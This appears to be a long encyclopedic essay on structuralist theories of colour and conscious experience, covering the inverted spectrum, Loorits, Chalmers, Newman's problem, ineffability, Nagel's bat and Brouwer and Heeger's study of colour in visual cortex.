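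### Rearranging colours and replacing them

If the asymmetries are real and no rearrangement of human colours preserves all the relations among them, then only one way of matching Anna's colours with Ben's preserves those relations. Structure alone would then determine which of his qualities corresponds to each of hers. Experiments that compare people's colours by structure depend on this. But it remains an open question whether the corresponding qualities are the same.

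In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) argued that no possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is sound. They proposed that a colour perception represents what it does because of its conceptual role, roughly the part it plays in how a person classifies and thinks about things. They then reduced the felt quality of the experience to the colour it represents. If both steps are right, two people whose perceptions have the same role experience the same quality.

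If exchanging red and green preserved every relation, the two colours would have exactly the same role, and a theory like this could not explain what makes one experience an experience of red and the other an experience of green. The asymmetries solve this problem by giving each colour its own role. But they do not support the reduction of quality to role, and without that reduction Kalderon and Hilbert can say only that Anna's qualities correspond to Ben's.

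A symmetry is a rearrangement of one set of qualities that preserves how alike they are. If a set has no symmetry, anyone who has the same qualities in different positions will judge some likenesses differently from other people. But a different set of qualities could still have the same structure. Suppose that three grey papers look to Anna like shades 0, 1 and 3 on an evenly spaced scale of lightness. The differences between them are 1, 2 and 3, and this structure has no symmetry. If the papers look to Ben like shades 1, 2 and 4, he finds the same differences. Every paper looks lighter to him than to her, but their judgments of how different the papers are would never reveal this. Ben has not rearranged Anna's three greys, because two of his, shades 2 and 4, are not among them.

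This works because the scale has room at the light end. If Anna saw every grey from black to white, Ben could have the same shift only if something could look lighter to him than white looks to her. Defenders of inversion therefore appeal to qualities that no ordinary person experiences. Palmer generalised his constraint from rearrangements of the familiar colours to any differences in colour experience. It therefore allows for these qualities too, and evidence that colour space is asymmetrical doesn't refute it.

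The unfamiliar qualities need not be very exotic. Reversing yellow and blue alone failed because it sent the purest yellow to (0, −10, 3), where people have no colour. If a man looking at lemons experienced a saturated blue as light as a lemon, all the distances among his colours would be normal. Most of his colour qualities would be ones other people have, with a few outside their range. The same reply works for MacLaury's reds and greens, because the man need only experience a pure green slightly darker than anyone else's.

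There is some evidence that people can experience colours outside the familiar range. In 2025 James Fong, Ren Ng and colleagues used a laser to stimulate almost exclusively the middle-wavelength cones in a small part of the retina. Ordinary light cannot do this, because any light that stimulates those cones also stimulates others. The five people they tested saw a blue-green more saturated than any they knew. So at least some limits on colour come from how light affects the eye, not from a lack of further qualities. But the new blue-green also had a new place in each person's colour space, so the experiment did not produce an inversion, which needs an unfamiliar quality in a familiar place.

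In his commentary on Palmer, Hardin doubted that wholly different qualities could have the full complexity of human colour. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an unrelated set of qualities had all the same asymmetries, including the oddity of brown. Newman's theorem doesn't answer Hardin's doubt, because the relation has to be likeness as the person experiences it. But the match might not be a coincidence. If the organisation of the brain determines which experiences seem alike, two people with the same organisation would experience the same likenesses, even if some other difference between their brains gave them different qualities.

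Anyone who accepts the individuation claim will deny that the man with the unusual lemons experiences blue. His experience of a lemon has the same place among his colours as yellow has among other people's, so on this view it *is* yellow. Calling it a very light blue compares it with other people's blue, and we cannot make that comparison from behaviour.

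## The view that experience is nothing but structure, 2014 to the present

Some philosophers accept the ontological claim that there is nothing to an experience of yellow except structure. This goes further than saying that the man with the unusual lemons experiences yellow. Someone who says that can still believe that yellow has a content, perhaps one that anything in yellow's place among the colours must have.

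### Epistemic and ontic versions

Kleiner adapts two terms from the philosophy of science. *Epistemic* phenomenal structural realism is the view that structure is all we can know about what an experience is like. The *ontic* version is the ontological claim that experience is nothing but structure. The epistemic version is broader than the knowledge claim, because it covers what people can learn about their own experience by introspection as well as what scientists can learn.

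The Australian philosopher David Chalmers places a third view, conceptual structural realism, between these two. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) defines it as the view that we can entertain only structural hypotheses about reality. He assumes that we can entertain a hypothesis exactly when we can express it, so this view is close to what Schlick said in London.

In a 2022 note, Chalmers added that the epistemic version without the ontic one is less attractive for experience than for matter. If electrons have an intrinsic nature, nobody has come across it, so we can easily believe that it exists but is unknowable. But if the look of red is an intrinsic quality, anyone looking at a tomato seems to know what it is. Chalmers favours the more modest view that a science of consciousness should concentrate on structure, even if experience also has knowable content. This is weaker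 than what Lee and Fink call methodological structuralism, because it allows scientific knowledge of content.

The ontic version is the most controversial. Negro (2025) opposes it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, and Chalmers opposes it too. Its defenders have to explain why red seems to have a quality of its own.

### Loorits on why red seems simple

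Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, begins with three statements that can't all be true:

1. Natural scientists can fully analyse the things they study in terms of structure.
2. Consciousness is, or has, something more than structure.
3. Natural scientists can explain consciousness.

Chalmers accepts the first two and concludes that traditional scientific methods can't fully explain consciousness. Loorits rejects the second. He prefers to do this by looking for a structure inside the experience of red, though he thinks that defining red through its similarities to other colours, as Clark did, would also work.

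He takes his account of this structure from a partly speculative theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They proposed that for each aspect of experience, such as a colour or a direction of movement, the brain has a small group of neurons, probably between 100 and 1,000, which they called an *essential node*. In their theory, a person becomes conscious of that aspect when the node's activity rises above a threshold. She can report it because the node is linked to brain areas that plan her actions.

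The node for red also has links to many other nodes, which reflect her past encounters with red things and, through her genes, those of her ancestors. When the node for red passes its threshold, these other nodes become slightly more active but stay below their own thresholds, so she can't report any of them. Together, though, they affect her attitude to what she sees. Loorits identifies the look of red with this network of unconscious associations.

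The networks for red and green affect the planning areas differently, so she can easily tell the two colours apart. But she has no access to the parts of either network, so red seems simple to her, and it seems to differ from green purely in quality. Loorits compares this with the difference between wood and stone, which an architect may treat as purely one of quality, although it depends on how the molecules are arranged.

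Loorits borrows an example from Dennett to show that an apparently simple quality can have parts. A low guitar note sounds simple until somebody plays its overtones separately. Afterwards the listener can hear the overtones in the original note. Loorits thinks most people would then agree that the overtones are more or less what makes it sound like a guitar and not a trumpet.

He imagines a device that could do the same for colours, by raising the activity of the associated nodes until the person became conscious of the associations. She would recognise them as parts of what red had been like all along. In his dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* (2019), Loorits suggests that sufficiently advanced brain stimulation could break up every quality in this way. If such a device failed to break up some quality, he says, that would be concrete evidence against his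 account.

The guitar note shows that introspection can mislead us about whether a quality is simple. But the parts the listener discovers are sounds with qualities of their own. Likewise, a painter who learns to see the yellow in orange has no reason to conclude that yellow is nothing but structure. Loorits replies that an association has no quality while it is unconscious and gains one only when it becomes conscious and activates its own network. This reply is consistent, but the guitar note can't support it, because nobody hears an overtone that has no quality.

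The experiment with the device would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that the smell of floor polish reminds a woman of her school, and that the device makes the memory vivid whenever she smells polish. The device may have revealed a part of the smell or only strengthened one of its effects. Loorits would ask her whether the memory had been part of the smell before. But if he is right, people are poor judges of what their qualities consist of, so her answer would be weak evidence. The same doubt applies to his suggestion that unconscious memories of a trauma may be parts of a depression rather than its causes.

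A person's associations also change throughout life, while red seems to keep looking much the same. Loorits can reply that a few new associations make little difference to so large a network. He should then expect red to look different to people with very different histories with red things, which would be worth testing if there were a way to compare their experiences.

If Loorits's account is correct, two people with the same brain structure can't have exchanged colours, and there can't be a *zombie*, an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being but without any experience. He compares exchanged colours with a sound that has all the overtones of a guitar but sounds like a trumpet, and a zombie with an object that has the same molecular structure as wood but isn't woody. These impossibilities follow from his account, so they aren't independent evidence for it, and his opponents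 argue that such an account must leave something out.

### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers published a short version of this argument in 2002, which Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, quotes. It runs as follows:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of its structure and its dynamics, meaning how the structure changes over time.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
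3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So we can't deduce truths about consciousness from physical descriptions.

If we know how all the molecules in a balloon are moving, we can work out the pressure, because pressure consists of their pushing on the rubber. According to Chalmers, no amount of such information about somebody's brain would let us work out what red looks like to her. He adds the premise that whatever we can't explain physically is not physical, and concludes that experience is something beyond the physical world.

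Daniel Stoljar, another Australian philosopher, objects that the argument depends on what "structure" means. He rejects all three premises if a truth about structure is simply a truth about a relation. He sees no reason why physicists can't also tell us about properties that are not relations. The shape of a region is not a relation, but we can deduce it from the distances between the region's points. And "this pain is more intense than that one" is a truth about consciousness that concerns a relation.

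The American philosopher Torin Alter replied that truths about consciousness are not *solely* about structure; the sentence about the two pains, for example, is also about pain. Stoljar answered that "the earth is heavier than the moon" is not solely about a relation either, since it is also about the physical world. So if adding "solely" saves the third premise, it also makes the first one false.

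The argument does better with a narrower meaning of "structure". In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers counts a description as structural if it uses only logical and mathematical terms, perhaps along with terms for laws, causes, fundamentality and parts. These terms don't include "heavier", but we can use them to define mass as whatever property plays the role that mass has in the laws of physics. Chalmers concedes that our ordinary concept of mass may involve how heavy things feel. He therefore thinks that the fundamental gap is between truths about experience and structural truths, not between truths about experience and physical truths.

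Others still resist the first premise, that all physical truths are purely structural. In *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, Mărăşoiu (2020) grants that the argument is valid but denies this premise, relying on everyday objects rather than the objects of physical theory. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* raises the possibility that a richer notion of structure could close the gap. But a physicalist who adopted that notion would have to admit that the traditional tools of the physical sciences can't fully characterise a system.

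Loorits can accept the first two premises. He denies the third, so the dispute is about whether truths about experience are structural. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers tries to describe an experience structurally in order to see what is missing. He pretends that an experience consists only of colours spread over a visual field. Each location has two coordinates, and each colour has three, for red–green, yellow–blue and brightness. An experience is then a function

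f(x, y) = (a, b, c)

that gives a colour for every location, where all the numbers lie between −1 and 1.

If we explain that *a* measures how red something looks, only someone who knows what red looks like will fully understand. If we say only that *a*, *b* and *c* are dimensions of colour, we can't tell red from blue, because (1, 0, 1) can stand for a red if the first number measures redness or a blue if it measures blueness. If we say only that they are dimensions of some kind of experience, the same function might describe sounds spread over a two-dimensional field.

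Chalmers thinks that a consistent structuralist should accept the last description as complete. On this view, "sounds" with exactly the structure of colours would be colours. A structuralist can also use the asymmetries Hardin described to tell red from blue.

Chalmers replies with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. He says she could learn every mathematical and structural fact about what people experience when they see roses and still not know what it is like to see one. The argument resembles Russell's about the blind man, but Mary knows the structure of colour experience as well as physics.

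Loorits answers that knowing what red is like consists in having a certain structure in one's own brain, and that reading about the structure doesn't produce it. In the same way, somebody can know everything about muscles without being strong. This explains why Mary can't see red by studying, but not yet why she should learn anything when she leaves the room. An engineer who has memorised a bridge's plans learns nothing about its structure when she first walks across it.

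But the engineer can see how the bridge fits together, and if Loorits is right, Mary can't do the same for red, because she has no access to the parts of the network. She would be more like a chemist who knows the molecules of every kind of wood but has never touched any, and so can't tell by touch which of her diagrams a piece of oak matches. Mary's surprise is therefore compatible with the ontological claim, and the story doesn't establish the third premise.

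Loorits explains the look of red by saying that the brain misperceives its own complex structure as a simple quality. It is harder to separate red from how it looks than to separate a straight stick from its bent look in water, because the look of red is what we wanted to explain. Loorits has explained why a brain that can tell two networks apart without access to their parts would *judge* that they differ in some simple, indescribable way. Chalmers can accept this and ask why the judgement comes with an experience. Loorits would say that once we have described the network and its effects, there is no experience left to explain.

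### Content as the nature of matter

*Russellian monists* accept the structure-and-dynamics argument. They hold that physics describes only the structural properties of matter, that matter also has non-structural properties, and that consciousness depends on both. They name their position after Russell, who thought that we know the quality only of our own percepts. In some versions, the non-structural properties are themselves experiences or simpler precursors of experience, so the content of experience would be, or come from, the intrinsic nature of matter.

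The American philosopher Derk Pereboom distinguishes two kinds of intrinsic property, which helps to separate this view from Loorits's. A brain's shape seems intrinsic to it because it doesn't depend on anything outside the brain, but it does depend on how the brain's parts are arranged. Pereboom calls such a property *comparatively* intrinsic. Loorits could say that the look of red is intrinsic to an experience in this way. Russellian monists need *absolutely* intrinsic properties, which do not come from relations among parts at any level.

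One reason to believe in such properties is that relations seem to need things to relate. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross deny this, and treat the things in scientific theories as useful devices with no fundamental existence. Loorits is sympathetic to their position. If they are wrong and matter has a non-structural basis, his claim that scientists can fully analyse matter in structural terms would also be in doubt.

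Russellian monists can also explain why zombies seem possible. We don't know the non-structural properties of matter, so we may fail to notice that anything with those properties and our structure would have to be conscious.

It is less clear how these properties would explain any particular experience. Red resembles orange more than it resembles green, and people's brain states resemble one another in corresponding ways. If the hidden natures of the particles in the brain had nothing to do with how the particles are arranged, this correspondence would be a remarkable coincidence. If the arrangement determines the quality, a structuralist will ask what the hidden natures add. A Russellian monist can reply that they are the reason there is any quality at all, but Loorits disputes this. He finds unconscious associations easier to believe in than basic elements whose nature we know nothing about,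 which is a reasonable preference but not much of an argument.

Stoljar proposes dropping the distinction between structural and non-structural properties, which he thinks is hard to control. On his *Nagelian monism*, named after the philosopher Thomas Nagel, consciousness depends on physical properties that only an ideal, finished physics could describe, and these need not be intrinsic. Chalmers's argument also challenges this view, because a finished physics that described only structure and dynamics would leave the same gap as current physics.

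### Does "the structure of experience is E" say anything?

Structuralists also face a difficulty, because Newman showed that any collection with enough members has some relation with any given pattern. Kleiner points out that this applies to experience as much as to matter. When researchers say that the structure of experience is E, they usually mean that the items in E are qualities of experience and that a relation with the specified pattern exists among them. If so, they have told us only how many qualities there are. For example, the claim that sweet, salty and sour form an order is true whatever they taste like, because they can be ordered alphabetically by name.

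This would defeat both versions of structuralism. The epistemic version would imply that we could know only how many qualities experience has, and the ontic version would imply that experience is nothing more than that number.

With human experience, we can often avoid the problem by indicating which relation we mean, for example by asking somebody to notice how alike two colours look, but we can't do this with a bat. Kleiner therefore thinks the difficulty is most serious for theories that are supposed to apply to any system. According to *integrated information theory*, we can calculate the structure of a system's experience from a mathematical description of the system and its current state. But the theory doesn't specify which feature of experience each part of that structure represents. Chalmers has called this its Rosetta Stone problem.

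Kleiner's solution is to require that the relation itself be experienced. He shows that weaker conditions fail. Suppose a woman sees a navy chip on her left and a pink one on her right. "Navy" comes before "pink" in the alphabet, and she experiences the navy chip as darker. If each relation in E only needed some experienced relation to go with it, her experience of "darker than" would satisfy the condition for alphabetical order. Requiring both relations to connect the same number of items doesn't help, since each connects two.

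He settles on the condition he worked out with Ludwig, that the experienced relation must persist through the same changes as the mathematical one. If the left chip turns purple and the right one lemon, their color names are no longer in alphabetical order, but she still experiences the left chip as darker. So "darker than" doesn't correspond to alphabetical order, and presumably no other experienced relation does either. Under this condition, "the structure of experience is E" can be false even if there are enough qualities.

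Kleiner worries about relations that have no symmetries. He characterises a relation by the rearrangements that preserve it, but the only rearrangement that preserves any of these relations is the trivial one, which moves nothing. One of his answers is that such a relation can't belong to the structure of experience. That would be hard to accept, because a series of five greys has no symmetries under "lighter than", and people do experience some greys as lighter than others.

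His formal definition doesn't seem to have this consequence, however. Its only test is whether a change preserves the relation among the particular items that the person experiences. If a dark grey and a middle grey change into a middle grey and a light grey, the second is still lighter than the first, and still looks lighter. The definition then requires only that some experienced relation holds among exactly the items that the mathematical relation connects.

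Chalmers prefers to require that the relations be natural. In *Phenomenal Structuralism* he suggests that the dimensions of experience may have to correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience, since otherwise any way of assigning numbers to experiences would count as a dimension. In later work on Carnap, he concludes from Newman's problem that no description of the world can begin with logical terms alone. Kleiner reasonably objects that what scientists regard as natural may change, and that experiences don't come with mathematical relations already in them, so we would still have to say what makes a natural feature correspond to a mathematical relation. Kleiner also says that his result challenges Chalmers's conclusion, but this seems wrong, because Kleiner's definition uses the concept of an experienced property, which isn't a logical term.

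Lyre's appeal to spatial and temporal relations is less useful here. Kleiner notes that Lyre was concerned with what a person can know about the world, not with what scientists mean when they ascribe a structure to experience. Even if we are directly acquainted with "before" and "to the left of", these relations don't order the hues, since orange is not between red and yellow in space or time.

Kleiner's condition seems to restore some content. If three greys differ in lightness and three tones differ in loudness, some experienced relation puts each set in order. But seeing that one grey is lighter than another differs from hearing that one tone is louder than another. Carnap had said that relations have qualities too, and Kleiner's condition does not specify which quality each relation has. A structuralist could distinguish lightness from loudness by adding more relations, such as those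 between greys and places in the visual field. But these must also be experienced relations, so the same question arises about their qualities.

The problem is minor for someone who accepts only the epistemic version. She has to admit that, besides the relation's pattern, we know that people experience it. The problem is more serious for the ontic version. The list "black, grey, white" is in both alphabetical order and order of lightness. The two relations connect the same pairs, yet we experience only the order of lightness. A longer list of colours would separate lightness from the alphabet, but by Newman's theorem some contrived relation would match lightness on that list too. So the pattern of lightness can't be what makes it an experienced relation.

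A defender of the ontic version can answer that lightness has effects that the contrived relation lacks, such as leading people to sort paint in a certain way. Shoemaker similarly defined likeness by its effect on beliefs. Loorits's networks also consist of neurons that really affect one another, not just a pattern that somebody could draw on them. Newman complained that Russell knew nothing about what "causal continuity" stood for, but neuroscientists can stimulate one group of neurons and see which others respond. If causal relations count as structure, as they do on Chalmers's list, then "experience is nothing but structure" is neither empty nor obviously false. It means that anything with the right causal organisation must experience red, which Chalmers denies when he says that zombies are conceivable.

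## Does structure explain why experience seems ineffable?

Anyone who holds that experience is nothing but structure has to explain why people find it so hard to put into words, since words convey structure rather well. Philosophers who believe in content have a ready explanation:

1. Language conveys only structure.
2. Experience has content beyond its structure.
3. So language cannot convey the content of experience.
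4. That is why experience seems ineffable.

The structuralist argument attributes the apparent ineffability of experience to the fact that language conveys only its structure, not its content. The premises don't fully support this conclusion. Even if language can't convey content, that may not be what people notice when they are lost for words. A man who struggles to tell his doctor what his pain is like, for example, may just have a small vocabulary.

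### The two premises

Schlick defended the claim that language conveys only structure partly by defining "expression" in a way that made the claim true. Zoltan Jakab, in *Ineffability of qualia* (2000), instead called an experience ineffable if no description would produce it in someone who understood the description but had never had the experience. By that standard handstands are ineffable too, because reading a description of a handstand doesn't put the reader in one. A fairer test is whether the hearer can *imagine* the experience, which descriptions often make possible. Someone who has never seen a blue triangle can imagine one if they have seen blue things and triangles and know the words for them.

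According to Jakab, red is ineffable because it has too little structure. Jakab compares it with the experience of a blue triangle, which has parts that people can have separately. Red has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, but nobody experiences its hue without the other two. On the reduction, by contrast, red has something besides structure.

Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, reply that more structure would not help. Suppose red consisted of two simpler experiences. A hearer who had never had either would learn only how they were combined, and if each had parts of its own, the same problem would recur. This is right about a hearer who starts with nothing, but one who had already had both simpler experiences might be able to combine them, as he does with the triangle. And someone who thinks red is only structure would say that a complete description,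 however long, left nothing out. Metzinger and Walde can object to this only by assuming that experience has content beyond its structure.

They also describe an experiment that seems to count against such content. When light of a single colour fills a person's whole visual field, the colour usually fades within three to six minutes. In a 1957 study, five of 16 observers reported that they stopped seeing altogether, and one described not even seeing blackness. Metzinger and Walde conclude that a colour cannot stand by itself in experience. But it doesn't follow that a colour is a relation, just as it doesn't follow that a candle flame is a relation to air because it can't exist without air. The observers also saw the colour for a few minutes before it faded, with nothing else in view to contrast with it.

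If words always leave something out when we describe an experience, perhaps the experience has content beyond its structure that words can't capture. This argument is reasonable only if nothing else explains equally well why experience is hard to describe.

### Faces, chords and pineapples

Suppose Ben has to meet Anna's brother at a station. She tells him that her brother has a long face and a slightly crooked nose, which fits several people on the platform. If she instead read out the distances between a thousand points on her brother's face, Ben would have an excellent description of its shape but still not know whom to look for. A photograph would solve the problem, even if it recorded the shape less exactly. Ben has seen plenty of noses and chins, so he isn't missing any basic experience, but he can't turn a list of numbers into a picture in his head.

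In *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, Dennett gives a similar explanation of apparently simple qualities. If our vision were as coarse as our sense of smell, he suggests, a passing bird would make the whole sky look indescribably "birdish". Music lovers and wine enthusiasts can learn to pick out the elements of what they once experienced as a single quality. He also cites David Huron, who used structured properties of the brain's representations to explain the distinctive character of each note of the scale, such as the way *do* sounds different from *re*.

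Someone may at first be able to describe a chord only as "bittersweet". After some lessons, she can hear and name its four notes, and a pianist can play the chord from her description. A defender of content will say that each note still has a quality of its own, as one could say of Loorits's guitar note. But the notes had those qualities before the lessons too, so the qualities can't explain why she can now describe the chord well enough for someone else to play it.

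Some failures to put experience into words have even more ordinary causes. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) attributes ineffability to information the brain loses between an experience and the report of it. Metzinger and Walde note that people can distinguish two very similar shades of turquoise side by side but can't recognise either one later.

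The taste of pineapple is a better case for the reduction. David Hume wrote in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that nobody can form a just idea of this taste without having tasted the fruit. Someone who wants to teach a child what scarlet or sweetness is like has to present the child with something scarlet or sweet. Content can therefore be ineffable without being private, because if the child's senses are like the teacher's, the two now share the content even though nobody has expressed it.

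Once a child has tasted pineapple, she can learn what to expect from a sweet by hearing that it "tastes of pineapple". The same sentence is almost useless to a child who has never tasted pineapple, even though the words and the taste are the same. A defender of the reduction can say that the sentence conveys only a relation, sameness of taste, and that the first child supplies the content from memory. That seems correct, but it means that the content of a taste doesn't prevent us from telling somebody about it, as long as they have had that taste before.

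### The missing shade of blue

Hume also described a case in which the hearer has not had the experience. He believed that simple ideas, the faint images we use in thinking, are copies of earlier *impressions*, meaning sensations and emotions as we first have them. He then imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Somebody lays out all the other blues in order, from the deepest to the lightest. The man will notice a gap, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbours do. Hume thought few people would deny that the man could form an idea of the missing shade by imagination alone. He admitted that this was an exception to his rule, but considered it too unusual to justify changing the rule.

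Suppose a man has seen blues at positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a scale of lightness. We can tell him to imagine the shade halfway between 3 and 5. If Hume is right, he can learn from this purely structural description what that shade looks like, though he has never seen it.

But the man relies on the blues he knows. If his blues looked to him the way yellows look to everyone else, the same instruction would lead him to imagine a shade of yellow. So the example shows that knowing a shade's place in a familiar series can be enough to imagine it, whether or not the shades have content. It does not show that structure by itself fixes a quality. Someone who believes in content need only add that it changes gradually along the series.

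Hume relied on his readers' agreement and did not say how to check the answer. We could show the man the real shade and ask whether it was the one he had imagined, but people are bad at remembering shades this similar. It is also unclear how he would imagine the shade. According to *Critique of first argument against the thesis*, a discussion of Hume, the man might think of a lighter blue as a weakened version of a darker one, since Hume allows the mind to diminish what the senses provide. But Hume also treated each shade as a separate simple idea, which makes it hard to see how one could be a weakened version of another.

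### Having a space and having a map of it

Hume thought that a person born blind has no idea at all of any colour. Such a person could learn the order of the colours from Schlick's double cone, but he would presumably still say that he doesn't know what blue looks like. A defender of the reduction would explain this by saying that he has learned the structure of colour and lacks only its content.

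Structuralists can instead explain ineffability by saying that a quality's place in a space of qualities means little to someone who lacks the rest of that space. Similarly, "two doors past the bakery" describes where a café is but only helps people who know the street, though nothing about the café need be inexpressible. Loorits imagines a woman who dreams of a tomato and wakes up in a world where nothing is red or round. The local people can't understand her account of the dream. He thinks she could still describe it in principle, by finding public things with the same structure.

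The comparison with the café fails in one respect. A stranger can use the directions if we give him a map, but the double cone is a map of the colours, and it doesn't show someone who has never seen colour what red looks like. The structuralist therefore has to say, as Loorits did about Mary, that having a colour space in one's own brain is different from knowing about one.

Suppose three people hear a complete description of how orange relates to everything else in human experience. The table shows what each account implies.

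| Hearer | If experience has content beyond structure | If experience is only structure |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen every colour except orange | Can imagine orange from the content of red and yellow | Can imagine orange from its place between red and yellow |
| Was born blind | Knows the structure of orange but not its content | Knows the structure of orange but doesn't have it |
| Has exchanged colours, with all relations intact | Imagines a different quality without knowing it | Cannot exist |

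The accounts disagree about whether the description left anything out. If experience has content beyond its structure, the description omitted the most important thing. Otherwise it was complete, and the blind man just can't use it the way a sighted person can. On either account he will say that he still doesn't know what orange looks like, so his ignorance is poor evidence for such content.

Defenders of the reduction also need the idea of a missing space. The missing shade of blue has as much content as any other colour, yet a description works for Hume's man and fails for the blind man. Content is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The description works for Hume's man because he has seen the neighbouring blues. Structuralists still have to explain why knowing everything about a structure should feel so unlike having it. With faces, the explanation was that Ben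 couldn't assemble the numbers into a picture, but he could do that with a pencil and enough patience, while the blind man has no similar remedy.

### Objective phenomenology

A bat finds its way by listening to the echoes of its own cries. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974, reissued in 2024), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can't imagine what this is like for the bat. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells us only what it would be like for *us* to behave as bats do. He allowed that we can form a rough conception of the bat's experience, for example that it uses sonar to perceive what is ahead of it in three dimensions, and that it probably feels pain and hunger.

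Nagel wrote that one person can know and say what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for the first to take up the other's point of view. So he did not think that the problem was privacy, and he rejected Poincaré's view that people can tell each other only about relations. He thought that we can describe human experience in some respects, but that only creatures like us will understand the description.

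At the end of the essay, Nagel proposed an *objective phenomenology*, which would describe experience, at least in part, to beings who cannot have it. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use for this. Structural features of perception might be easier to describe, he thought, though something would be left out. He later complained that a critic had read him as saying we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He said that the discoveries of the zoologist Donald Griffin and others about bats' experiences were exactly the kind of thing he had in mind.

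In *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013), Richard Atkins tried to defend the comparison between scarlet and a trumpet's blare. Using concepts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he argued that seeing one and hearing the other have the same structure. If so, a blind man who has heard a trumpet can learn something true about seeing scarlet. But he learns only what the two experiences have in common, not how they differ.

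Andrew Lee works out the proposal in detail in *Objective Phenomenology*. He defines a *point of view* as a set of capacities for having experiences, and calls a fact *objective* if one can understand it from every point of view. Understanding a fact does not require knowing whether it is true. For example, we understand what it would mean for the universe to contain a prime number of electrons, though nobody will ever count them.

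Lee thinks we form concepts of experiences in four ways. We can attend to an experience, abstract from several, extrapolate along a dimension we already know, or combine experiences we have had separately. Extrapolation lets us conceive of a shade of blue we have never seen. Someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet, but never at the same time, can combine the two experiences to conceive of having them together. None of these methods can give humans a concept of what a bat experiences through sonar, which means that many facts about the bat's experience are not objective.

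According to Lee, structural facts are different. A purely structural fact is just the fact that certain things are experiences and have a certain structure. Understanding it requires the concept of experience and structural concepts such as part, number and magnitude. Any creature with a point of view has experiences, so it can form the concept of experience. The structural concepts are those of mathematics and physics, which we already regard as objective. Lee concludes that creatures with entirely different senses could in principle understand every structural fact about each other's experience.

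Facts about structure can be informative. Suppose we learn that one family of an alien's experiences has exactly the structure of human colour experience, while another varies in seven dimensions. We would still have no idea what either was like in quality, but we would have ruled out many possibilities. We could also make the description as specific as we liked without making it harder for the alien's distant neighbours to understand.

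Lee concedes that no set of structural facts fully describes what an experience is like. He adds that a list of the experience's qualities wouldn't either, because it would omit how those qualities are arranged. So he accepts the reduction's premise that there is more to experience than structure. But he gives us reason to restrict its other premise. Perhaps only structure can be conveyed to *every* possible hearer, while people who can see red can tell one another much more. If so, the reduction works best for bats and aliens, and explains much less about why people have trouble describing their experiences to each other.

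Newman's objection applies here too, except where Lee's examples name a particular relation, such as similarity. Lee would presumably count similarity as purely structural, unlike "redder than", since tables can be similar as well as experiences. But Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", is harder to answer for a bat than for a person. We could learn that a bat's experiences differ in some respect it notices, and what pattern the differences form, which is modest but not trivial.

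Understanding such a hypothesis is also much easier than finding out whether it is true. Lee asks us to suppose that we know every physical fact about some creature, and also that it is conscious. He thinks this knowledge would not entail whether its experiences vary in one dimension or in ten, though it might make one answer more plausible. Similarly, an experiment can show that one of Griffin's bats distinguishes two echoes without showing that they sound different to it. Lee expects that researchers will need principles connecting physical facts with experience, and will have to find them partly through first-person methods.

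## Matching experience to brain activity by structure, 2009 to the present

When somebody looks at a ripe tomato, cells respond in her retina, in several areas of her visual cortex and in the parts of her brain that prepare her to say "red". All this activity accompanies her experience of red, but some of it may only help to cause it, and some may only result from it. A scientist could use any of this activity to predict what she sees, so correlation alone isn't enough to identify the activity the experience depends on.

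Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, propose using the similarities among experiences to narrow down the possible neural correlates of consciousness. Red looks more like orange than like green, so the brain's response to red should be more like its response to orange than its response to green. Under what they call the *structural similarity constraint*, activity in a brain area can be the basis of colour experience only if its responses to different colours resemble one another as the colours do. The activity itself doesn't have to be red, just as closely spaced lines on a weather map can stand for a steep change in air pressure although the pressure is the same all over the paper.

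### Eight colours in nine brain areas

Fink and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a study designed for another purpose. In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) studied how different visual areas represent colour. They scanned five people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The participants saw eight colours of equal lightness that formed a ring around grey, with equal steps between neighbours in a standard colour space. They did not have to judge the colours. To keep their attention steady, they watched a stream of black and white letters and pressed a button whenever a black K came straight after a white one.

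The average response of an area generally didn't distinguish the colours, so Brouwer and Heeger looked at the pattern of responses across the area. They trained a program on all but one of the scanning runs and then had it identify the colours in the remaining run. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the program's accuracy.

| Area | Average of the five people | All five people's data combined |
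|---|---|---|
| V1 | 56% | 93% |
| V2 | 42% | 73% |
| V3 | 39% | 73% |
| V4 | 33% | 73% |
| VO1 | 27% | 48% |
| LO1 | 25% | 32% |
| LO2 | 20% | 39% |
| V3A/B | 20% | 23% |
| MT+ | 20% | 32% |

In V1, V2 and V3, the program did better than chance for all five people. In V4 and VO1 it did so for at least three of them, and in the other areas for only one or two.

The program can identify eight colours as long as their patterns differ, regardless of which patterns are alike. So these figures make V1 look like the best candidate, but they don't show whether similar colours produce similar patterns there. In the same way, a librarian can find any book by its number even if the library numbers its books in order of purchase rather than by subject.

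To find out which patterns were alike, Brouwer and Heeger reduced the responses in each area to the two dimensions along which they varied most. In V4, the eight colours formed a rough circle in the right order. So did those in VO1, except that one colour was out of place. In V1, repeated responses to the same colour lay closest together, which is why the program identified them so well. But colours that were neighbours in the V1 plot did not always look alike.

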